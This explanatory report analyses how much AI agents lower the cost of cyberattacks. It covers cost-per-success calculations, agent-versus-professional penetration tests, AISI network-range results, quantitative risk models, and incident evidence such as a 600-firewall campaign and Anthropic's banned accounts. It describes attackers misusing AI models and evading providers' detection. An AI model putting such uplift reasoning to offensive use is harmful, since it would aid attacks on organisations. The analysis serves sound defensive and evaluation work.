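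| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Each stage's share of the total cost limits what savings at that stage can achieve. If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, the same budget would pay for only 1.56 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.64). Halving the cost of every stage would pay for twice as many. An agent that saves a moderate amount of work throughout an operation can therefore be worth more to an attacker than one that eliminates the most expensive stage. An attacker who downloads ready-made tools has already avoided much of the cost of weaponisation, so savings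 on the remaining stages matter more.

The estimates are rough. Each expert covered two attacks, so only one or two people estimated the cost of each attack. The average cost of actions on objectives was $525,000 with SolarWinds and $16,500 without it. Famous attacks also tend to be elaborate, and a routine theft from a small firm may have quite different proportions.

When the researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model from Google, it solved 11 of 50 challenges. They concluded that AI at the time mostly increased attackers' speed and scale. In this first trial of the framework, they reported success rates and charted where costs might fall, but did not measure savings in hours or dollars.

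### Agents and professional testers on one network

Lin and colleagues also recorded spending in their test of agents and ten professionals on a university network. Their summary says that some versions of their ARTEMIS harness cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and finished ahead of half the professionals. The version that came second overall used several models and cost $59 an hour, nearly as much as a professional.

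Dividing the cost of ten hours' work by the number of valid findings gives a cost per success.

| Who did the work | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average participant, at the average US salary for the job | $601 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Average participant, at the fee the study paid | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |

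The agents are cheaper in every comparison in the table, but the table leaves out the cost of supervising them. A researcher watched each agent at all times and could stop it, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Paying one supervisor $60 an hour would raise the cost to about $130 per valid finding for both versions of ARTEMIS, which is more than the cost per valid finding for a professional on the average salary. A criminal who didn't mind damaging the network could do without the supervisor, but would still have to deal with false findings, which made up five of the GPT-5 version's eleven findings. In one false finding, the agent reported that it had logged in when the site had only sent it back to the login page.

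The agents and the professionals also found different flaws, so an hour of one didn't simply replace an hour of the other. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw reachable through a graphical interface, and both versions of ARTEMIS missed it. Modern browsers wouldn't load an old server's web page, so no professional managed to exploit that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS broke into it. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty seems to have been noticing the flaws, since it could usually do the technical work once it knew where to look.

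With ten professionals and a single run of each version, the study is too small to establish how much human labour an agent can replace in general. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

### What one success costs

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing models economically, divides the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If a person has to set up or check each attempt, that time belongs in the sum:

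cost per success = (*C* + *h* × *w*) / *p*,

where *C* is what the model costs per attempt, *h* is the hours of skilled time each attempt needs, *w* is the hourly wage and *p* is the success rate. If a model never succeeds, its cost per success is infinite, however cheap its attempts are.

A price per attempt can mislead when the attempt doesn't finish the task. AISI reported that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. None of the three had finished the attack, so these are prices for partial work. AISI made a fairer comparison by pairing models on short tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open-weight models are much cheaper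 on work they can do reliably.

Another common way to understate the total is to quote only the cost of successful attempts. Agents often run for a long time before giving up, so failures can cost more than successes. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tested coding agents on security tasks and found that GPT-5 in Codex spent an average of $0.15 on each task it solved and $0.51 on each one it failed. The average cost across all attempts implies that about two-thirds succeeded. With failures included, each success cost about $0.40, more than two and a half times the $0.15 figure. For GPT-5.5, a failure cost eight times as much as a success.

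Published costs also tend to omit human labour. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) states that its dollar figures exclude the time analysts spend reviewing results. In a case study of security testing on its own systems, AISI reports that a model discovered a multi-step attack for under £150 in tokens, and that the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. Those figures don't include the work of its most experienced engineers, who had to separate the important reports from the noise. Automated source code analysis was easy to set up but took more human time than any other method.

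Rob Bowley used this kind of calculation in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (April 2026) to argue that a human was still cheaper than Mythos Preview, which had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Bowley estimated that each attempt cost about $880, or roughly $2,900 to $3,500 per success. AISI estimated at the time that an expert would need 14 hours, which would cost about $1,750 to $2,650 at $125 to $190 an hour.

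Bowley was right to count the failures, but his $880 figure is probably too high. He started from about $80 for the best Opus 4.6 run, multiplied by five to account for Mythos Preview's higher price per token, and then more than doubled the result because the later steps need more tokens. But AISI limited its runs to 100 million tokens, and the Opus run had already been given that many. At five times AISI's price for Opus, a full run with Mythos Preview would cost about $425.

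The table shows the cost per success at this lower price, and then with the higher success rate of Mythos Preview's later version. The last column adds two hours of checking per attempt at $150 an hour. The two hours are an assumption, since AISI hasn't published a figure.

| Assumptions | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowley's, April 2026 | $880 | 30% | $2,933 | $3,933 |
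| Price limited by the token cap | $425 | 30% | $1,417 | $2,417 |
| Later version of the model | $425 | 60% | $708 | $1,208 |

At the same wage, an expert would cost $2,100 for 14 hours, or $3,000 for the 20 hours that AISI now estimates. In April, whether the model was cheaper depended on how much checking it needed and which estimate of expert time was right. The later version is cheaper on either estimate, even with up to five and a half hours of checking per attempt. Bowley also assumed that the expert would succeed every time, which AISI hasn't tested, and would be at least as quick as the model. Someone in a hurry could start four runs of the original model at once and have a 76 percent chance that at least one would finish, if the runs were independent.

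The December results for Zero Energy weaken his conclusion further. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even on a pessimistic reading of AISI's results, in which each run costs $900 and 74 percent succeed, a success would cost about $1,200. An expert paid $150 an hour would have to take over the network in eight hours to match that. The comparison applies only under AISI's test conditions, some of which favoured the models.

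The ratios are even larger on deliberately vulnerable networks. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a junior tester would cost 10 to 21 times as much as an agent on one such practice network. It calls the comparison illustrative, because the network makes the agent look better and a human tester also provides judgement and advice on repairs.

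### Savings an attacker can use

Doing a task cheaply in a test helps an attacker only if that task was what limited him. DeepMind's researchers define a "bottleneck" by cost, which can hide this problem, because a stage can take 2 percent of the budget and still stop nine attacks out of ten. Making the other stages free would save nearly all the money without changing the success rate. For a ransomware gang, the limit may also lie outside the intrusion, for example in negotiating with victims or laundering payments. If its negotiators can handle only 20 victims a month, a tool that breaks into 200 companies won't increase its income tenfold.

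Attackers would not always have paid for the hours of labour that AI replaces. Suppose a teenager and an intelligence agency each use an AI agent to do 20 hours of expert work, worth $3,000 at $150 an hour. The teenager would never have hired an expert, so he has saved nothing, but there is now a victim who would otherwise have been safe. The agency would have carried out the attack anyway, so it has saved $3,000 and caused no extra harm, unless it gives its staff another target. An evaluator's table would show the same $3,000 for both. To estimate uplift from these figures, the evaluator has to specify who the attacker is and what that attacker would have done without AI.

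The wage is just as uncertain. The sources above use figures from $60 an hour, for an average American tester, to about $240, based on DeepMind's $500,000 salary. Skilled criminals in some countries may work for far less. Assuming 20 hours of expert work and two hours of checking, the later version of Mythos Preview saves money only if skilled people cost more than about $43 an hour. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes attackers ranging from states with large teams to thrill seekers who rely on public hacking tools, and notes that published cost estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude. A range of wages is therefore much more informative than a single dollar figure for "the attacker".

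An agent that usually fails can still be profitable when there are many targets. Suppose an intruder could extort $5,000 from each of many small companies. A human expert costs $2,100 per attempt and succeeds 30 percent of the time, so each attempt brings in $1,500 on average and loses $600. An agent costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 2 percent of the time, so each attempt brings in $100 on average, for a profit of $80. Over 10,000 attempts, the agent would make a profit of $800,000, with about 200 victims. Zhuo and colleagues expect this to expose niche and custom systems that attackers used to ignore because each one took too much manual effort.

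The calculation changes if failures have other costs. If one failed attempt in 500 led the police to seize equipment worth $50,000, the seizures would cost the attacker an average of about $98 per attempt, more than the $80 each attempt makes. A spy who wants one particular network also benefits little from cheap failures, because the first attempt may alert its defenders.

### From uplift to expected harm

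Quantitative risk models try to bring these considerations together in one figure. The nonprofit SaferAI has published the most detailed ones for AI-assisted hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each one,

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

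Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in expected damage. If AI increased the number of attackers by 20 percent, their attempts by 50 percent, their success rate by 30 percent and the damage by 10 percent, expected damage would rise to about 2.6 times its original level. Labour savings are not a separate factor. They mainly increase the first two, because attacks that take less labour attract new people and let existing attackers try more often.

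The researchers first estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get negligible help from AI, using historical data, case studies and a review by a security expert. To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divide it into steps and estimate the chance of each step given success at the one before. Next, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The benchmarks are Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Finally, a computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that expert judgement fills gaps in the data.

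The data have many gaps because attackers rarely publish their costs, staffing or failures, and victims often keep quiet. Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for that scenario alone, so the researchers asked a language model to play five experts with different backgrounds for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

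In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No factor was consistently the most important, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. This fits poorly with the cost-collapse argument, under which we would expect many more attempts. The simulated experts' explanation was that attackers would still lack infrastructure and would risk attracting the police. That may be right, but it is a language model's guess, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

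The benchmark inputs are also out of date. The researchers treated solving 55 percent of Cybench as the current level of AI and solving all of it as a future level, which Mythos Preview reached within months. Both benchmarks consist of separate tasks, so an expert has to guess what a score implies for an agent that can run a whole operation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still lists SaferAI's method as one of only two main approaches. Modellers could replace some of this guesswork by giving their experts the measured cost per success of whole simulated attacks, including the hours of human checking. The experts would then estimate how many more attempts a particular kind of attacker would make at that cost.

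## Using evidence from real attacks

SaferAI's models need estimates of how attackers behave once AI makes their work easier, and only real attacks provide direct evidence of this. Attackers choose their own targets and decide when to give up, and real networks have forgotten servers, staff who reuse passwords and sometimes defenders who notice the attack. A single incident is also enough to refute a claim that attackers can't do something outside the laboratory.

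Incidents such as GTG-1002 lack a comparison condition, because investigators never see the same attacker attempt the same campaign without AI. Any claim about uplift based on an incident therefore combines what investigators observed with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Threat reports often contain only one sentence about that estimate, after many pages about the observations.

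### The campaign against 600 firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices control the traffic entering and leaving a network. Their owners had left them reachable from the internet with weak passwords, and the attacker exploited no vulnerability in the devices themselves. Amazon thinks the attacker was one person or a small group, motivated by money and with no known link to a state. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services for planning, programming and reporting.

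In several organisations the attacker went on to take over the internal network and tried to reach the backups, which can be a step towards deploying ransomware. But Amazon judged the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker struggled to adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against better-protected systems, after which the attacker usually moved to an easier target.

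Amazon concluded that a campaign of this size would once have required "a significantly larger and more skilled team". It based this on files the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server. The files contained so many custom programs, of so many kinds, that the investigators would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. They also showed that the attacker could do little when the AI's plans failed.

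The failures are the better evidence. Someone who can't work out why a standard attack failed probably couldn't have written all that software alone. How the attacker performed after the AI's plans stopped working gives a rough idea of what they could have done without AI, and this is usually the closest thing to a comparison condition in a real incident.

However, while this suggests that the attacker couldn't have written the programs, it doesn't show that the campaign needed them. Amazon found the software simple and likely to break in unusual conditions, with more effort spent on formatting than on function. The amount of code is a poor measure of labour when a model writes it, because a model can easily produce a thousand unnecessary lines. A competent programmer might have done the job with existing tools and a few short scripts. Amazon doesn't estimate how many hours or people the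 campaign would have taken.

The figure of 600 also comes from the stage where AI was probably least necessary. An ordinary script can try common passwords on many similar devices, and the attacker averaged only about 15 successes a day. AI could have made more difference later, inside the networks, but Amazon doesn't say in how many organisations the attacker got that far.

Without AI, the attacker might have downloaded a ready-made script and got into 400 firewalls but no internal networks. In that case, AI added 50 percent to the number of firewalls breached and accounted for all the deeper intrusions. The attacker might instead have given up in the first week, in which case AI accounted for nearly everything the attack achieved. Amazon's evidence is compatible with both scenarios.

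Data on earlier campaigns could narrow this range. Cybersecurity Dive notes that hackers had frequently targeted FortiGate firewalls in the preceding months. If investigators knew how many people ran those campaigns and how many devices they reached, they could test Amazon's claim much better than by counting programs. Cybersecurity Dive otherwise relies on Amazon's account, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

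The attacker's failures show the limits of an unskilled person using the commercial models of early 2026, but they are weak evidence about later agents. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over AISI's hardened network in every run without human help.

### Sorting 832 accounts by technique

A large collection of cases can reveal patterns that a single campaign can't. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these accounts from a larger group banned in that period because they had enough detail about what the users did.

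The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It groups them under 14 tactics, or aims, such as gaining access or stealing data. The accounts produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Most of the activity was preparation. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network.

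Security analysts have traditionally treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable attacker. It is no longer a reliable sign when the attacker uses AI. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

The number of techniques an account used also correlated weakly (0.27) with the risk score that Guru and colleagues gave it. In a simple linear model, it would explain about 7 percent of the variation in scores (0.27²). GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

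A catalogue of techniques doesn't show how an attacker combines them. Suppose two people use Claude for the same 16 techniques, so their accounts get the same 16 labels. One asks for 16 unrelated programs over six months and never runs half of them. The other has an agent use all 16 techniques against one company in an afternoon and choose each step based on the result of the last.

The labels don't record the order of the steps, and 16 steps can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, nearly all of them useless. The labels also omit how many victims the attacker pursued at once and whether a person or a model made each decision. A list of techniques may therefore show what knowledge an AI supplied, but it provides almost no evidence about integration, sequencing or scaling.

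Guru and colleagues want the catalogue to include new categories for this behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue. A label for orchestration would help, but an agent that linked two steps could get the same label as one that ran most of an espionage campaign. Investigators would learn more by recording the longest series of steps without a human decision, how often one step used the result of another, and how many victims the agent attacked at once.

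### What the risk score rewards

The score has three parts, which add up to 100 points.

| Part of the score | Maximum | What it covers | Difficulty in using it to measure uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The attacker's intent, skill and evasion, and other intelligence about them | Much of this would be the same without AI |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and the risk of the interface | Agentic tools score highest |
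| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences | Harm that never happened can earn points |

Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them, because they want to notice a dangerous account even when one part is missing or unclear. For example, an account with full marks for threat and vulnerability but none for impact scores 70. Adding makes sense for a team deciding whom to investigate first, but it means the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as the researchers acknowledge. The score doesn't measure uplift either, because it doesn't subtract what the attacker could have done without Claude.

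Claude grades the attacker's technical skill from the prompts and tool use, which makes it hard to separate the person's skill from the model's. If someone typed one vague sentence and an agent took 300 expert steps, the record might look like the work of an expert. When Guru and colleagues removed this grade, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the new ranking of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96 with the original. The grade therefore has little effect on the ranking. However, Anthropic's automated safety classifiers also supply some of the points for impact.

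A more obvious problem is that the risk score gives agentic coding tools extra points because they can automate actions. The researchers then conclude that agentic orchestration distinguishes the most dangerous attackers, which is partly a result of how they designed the score. This matters less than it first appears because about 80 percent of the accounts used Claude Code, so the extra points can't explain why one of them scored so much higher than the rest. Accounts that used only a chat window also had risk scores statistically indistinguishable from those of accounts that used only agentic tools.

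GTG-1002's perfect score is a bigger problem. An account can reach 100 only with full marks on all three parts, including 35 points for threat and 30 for impact. The group probably earned many of those points because it had state backing and government victims. It might have earned them even if its hackers had only asked Claude for advice and typed every command themselves. Guru and colleagues show that the number of techniques doesn't explain the score, but they never scored orchestration separately, so they haven't shown that orchestration explains it.

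The researchers could use their existing data to test whether orchestration marks a dangerous attacker. Reviewers who hadn't seen the risk scores could rate how extensively each of the 832 users linked steps together, and the researchers could compare those ratings with the number of confirmed victims. The case would be much stronger if orchestration predicted victims among attackers of similar skill and resources.

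In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate and notes that a human directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. Autonomy can make an operation larger, faster and cheaper, but the damage also depends on what the attacker steals and from whom.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the next six, but Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain some of this. If the scores followed a bell curve, a rise of only about 0.6 standard deviations in the average would produce the whole change. More detailed records of live intrusions could account for part of that rise even if the attackers hadn't changed. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and attackers still used Claude mostly in the early stages of attacks, with a slight shift towards work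 inside networks.

### Which attacks get into the reports

An attack appears in an AI company's report only if the attacker used that company's model, the company noticed, its investigators learned enough to describe what happened, and someone decided the case was worth publishing. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. They can show what some attackers now do, but not how common it is.

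Even when a company detects an attack, its record of that attack may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools and sometimes use different models at different points in an operation. The firewall attacker used at least two AI services, so no single provider would have seen the whole campaign. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no record with any AI company.

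Careless attackers are probably over-represented in this evidence. Amazon could describe the firewall campaign in detail because the attacker had left the plans and stolen data publicly accessible. Google found evidence of an automated exploitation system through a similar mistake, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Experts who protect their servers may gain just as much from AI without outsiders being able to study them.

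AI-run attacks may also be easier to catch. Markovic quotes Google's finding that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces. Suppose agents carry out 100 intrusions and people carry out another 100 by hand, and investigators detect 60 of the agent intrusions and 20 of the manual ones. Agents would account for half of all intrusions but three-quarters of the known ones. Google expects agents to become stealthier, so a future fall in reported cases could mean agents had become better at hiding.

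Selection can even distort the relationship between two features of an attack, such as how many techniques it uses and how dangerous it is. In a hypothetical set of 400 malicious accounts, half use many techniques and half are dangerous, and the two features are unrelated. If a company notices only accounts that use many techniques or are dangerous, it misses the 100 that use few techniques and aren't dangerous.

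| 400 imaginary accounts | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Many techniques | 100, all detected | 100, all detected |
| Few techniques | 100, all detected | 100, none detected |

Among the accounts the company detects, half of those that use many techniques are dangerous, compared with all of those that use few, so using many techniques would look like a sign that an account is safe. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its detection works anything like this, but the weak correlation among its banned accounts may not hold for attackers in general.

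Google draws on broader evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) uses investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, as well as activity in Gemini models and Google's own research. An investigation that starts with a victim can find an attacker who used any company's model, or none. But the victim has to notice the intrusion and call for help, and the investigators may not be able to tell whether the attacker used AI.

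### New capabilities or more efficient attacks

The companies seem to disagree about whether AI has given attackers anything new. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI found no evidence of new tactics or of its models giving attackers novel offensive capabilities. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering team, described the benefit as "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*.

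A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations. The February 2026 edition again emphasised productivity. By May, Google was describing attackers' use of AI as industrial in scale. Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, added that Google had, for the first time, found a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

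Google's most recent findings support both sides. According to Markovic, Google said in November 2026 that the mechanics of intrusions were unchanged and that the new challenge was their speed and scale. But for the first time, it had also seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without a human. The attackers' system worked from newly released patches, so it attacked flaws the software's makers had already fixed. The same month, the FBI warned that since at least August, attackers had been using one openly available agent framework against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

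Anthropic's September report similarly concludes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique and that the economics had changed instead. But it also describes a group that found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and a lone hacktivist who exploited an undocumented flaw. Anthropic evidently doesn't count a new flaw as a new technique if the kind of attack is familiar. An evaluator applying Amazon's cyber threshold, which requires new vulnerabilities, would have to treat those two cases very differently from the firewall campaign.

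Much of the disagreement disappears once each report specifies who a capability is new to. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Large teams could already do that, but it may well have been new to this person. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar argument from Google. OpenAI's "net new" rule would count a large enough gain in efficiency as uplift, even if the company's threat reports described it as nothing new.

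"Nation-state-level reach" is still too generous a description of the firewall attacker, who reached a great many weak targets and failed against strong ones.

OpenAI's 2025 statement also came out before GTG-1002 was publicly known. Its later reports add little on network intrusions. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly concern scams and covert influence campaigns, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two more influence campaigns. Flossman also said that OpenAI's models refused clearly malicious requests. A company whose safeguards work will see only small gains for attackers in its own records, even if the same attackers get much more help from another model.

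### Comparing attackers with their own past

Most of the figures in these reports lack a matching figure for attacks without AI. Anthropic describes intrusions that took two or three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who used agents to plan, build and run a credential-theft campaign in less than six hours. Skilled people with good scripts can also work quickly, and neither report says how long the same attackers took before they used AI.

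Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't is becoming impossible. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that we can now assume all attackers use it in some capacity and have benefited. If he is right, attackers who use AI can only be compared with attackers from the past. Investigators have followed some hacking groups for years and could compare a group's number of victims per month before and after it adopted AI. They would have to allow for new members, practice and better conventional software, any of which could also increase the number of victims.

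Aggregate figures on attacks avoid the need to identify which attackers used AI. Markovic reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. If exploits appeared independently at the 2025 rate, a month with at least 22 would happen about once in 30,000 months, so chance is a poor explanation. But defenders may have become better at noticing such exploits, and one month doesn't establish a trend. Zero-day counts are also the wrong measure of orchestration. A much closer measure would be the monthly number of victims per attacking group, limited to intrusions that used only known flaws and public tools.

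Bans offer another possible comparison, because they take a model away from a particular attacker on a known date. If investigators can still follow the group through its victims, they can see whether it slows down. However, companies are most likely to notice an attacker during a burst of activity, which might have ended anyway. Comparing the group with similar ones that the company happened to detect a month later would help correct for this. It would not help if the banned group immediately switched to a free model, because the group would never have gone without AI.
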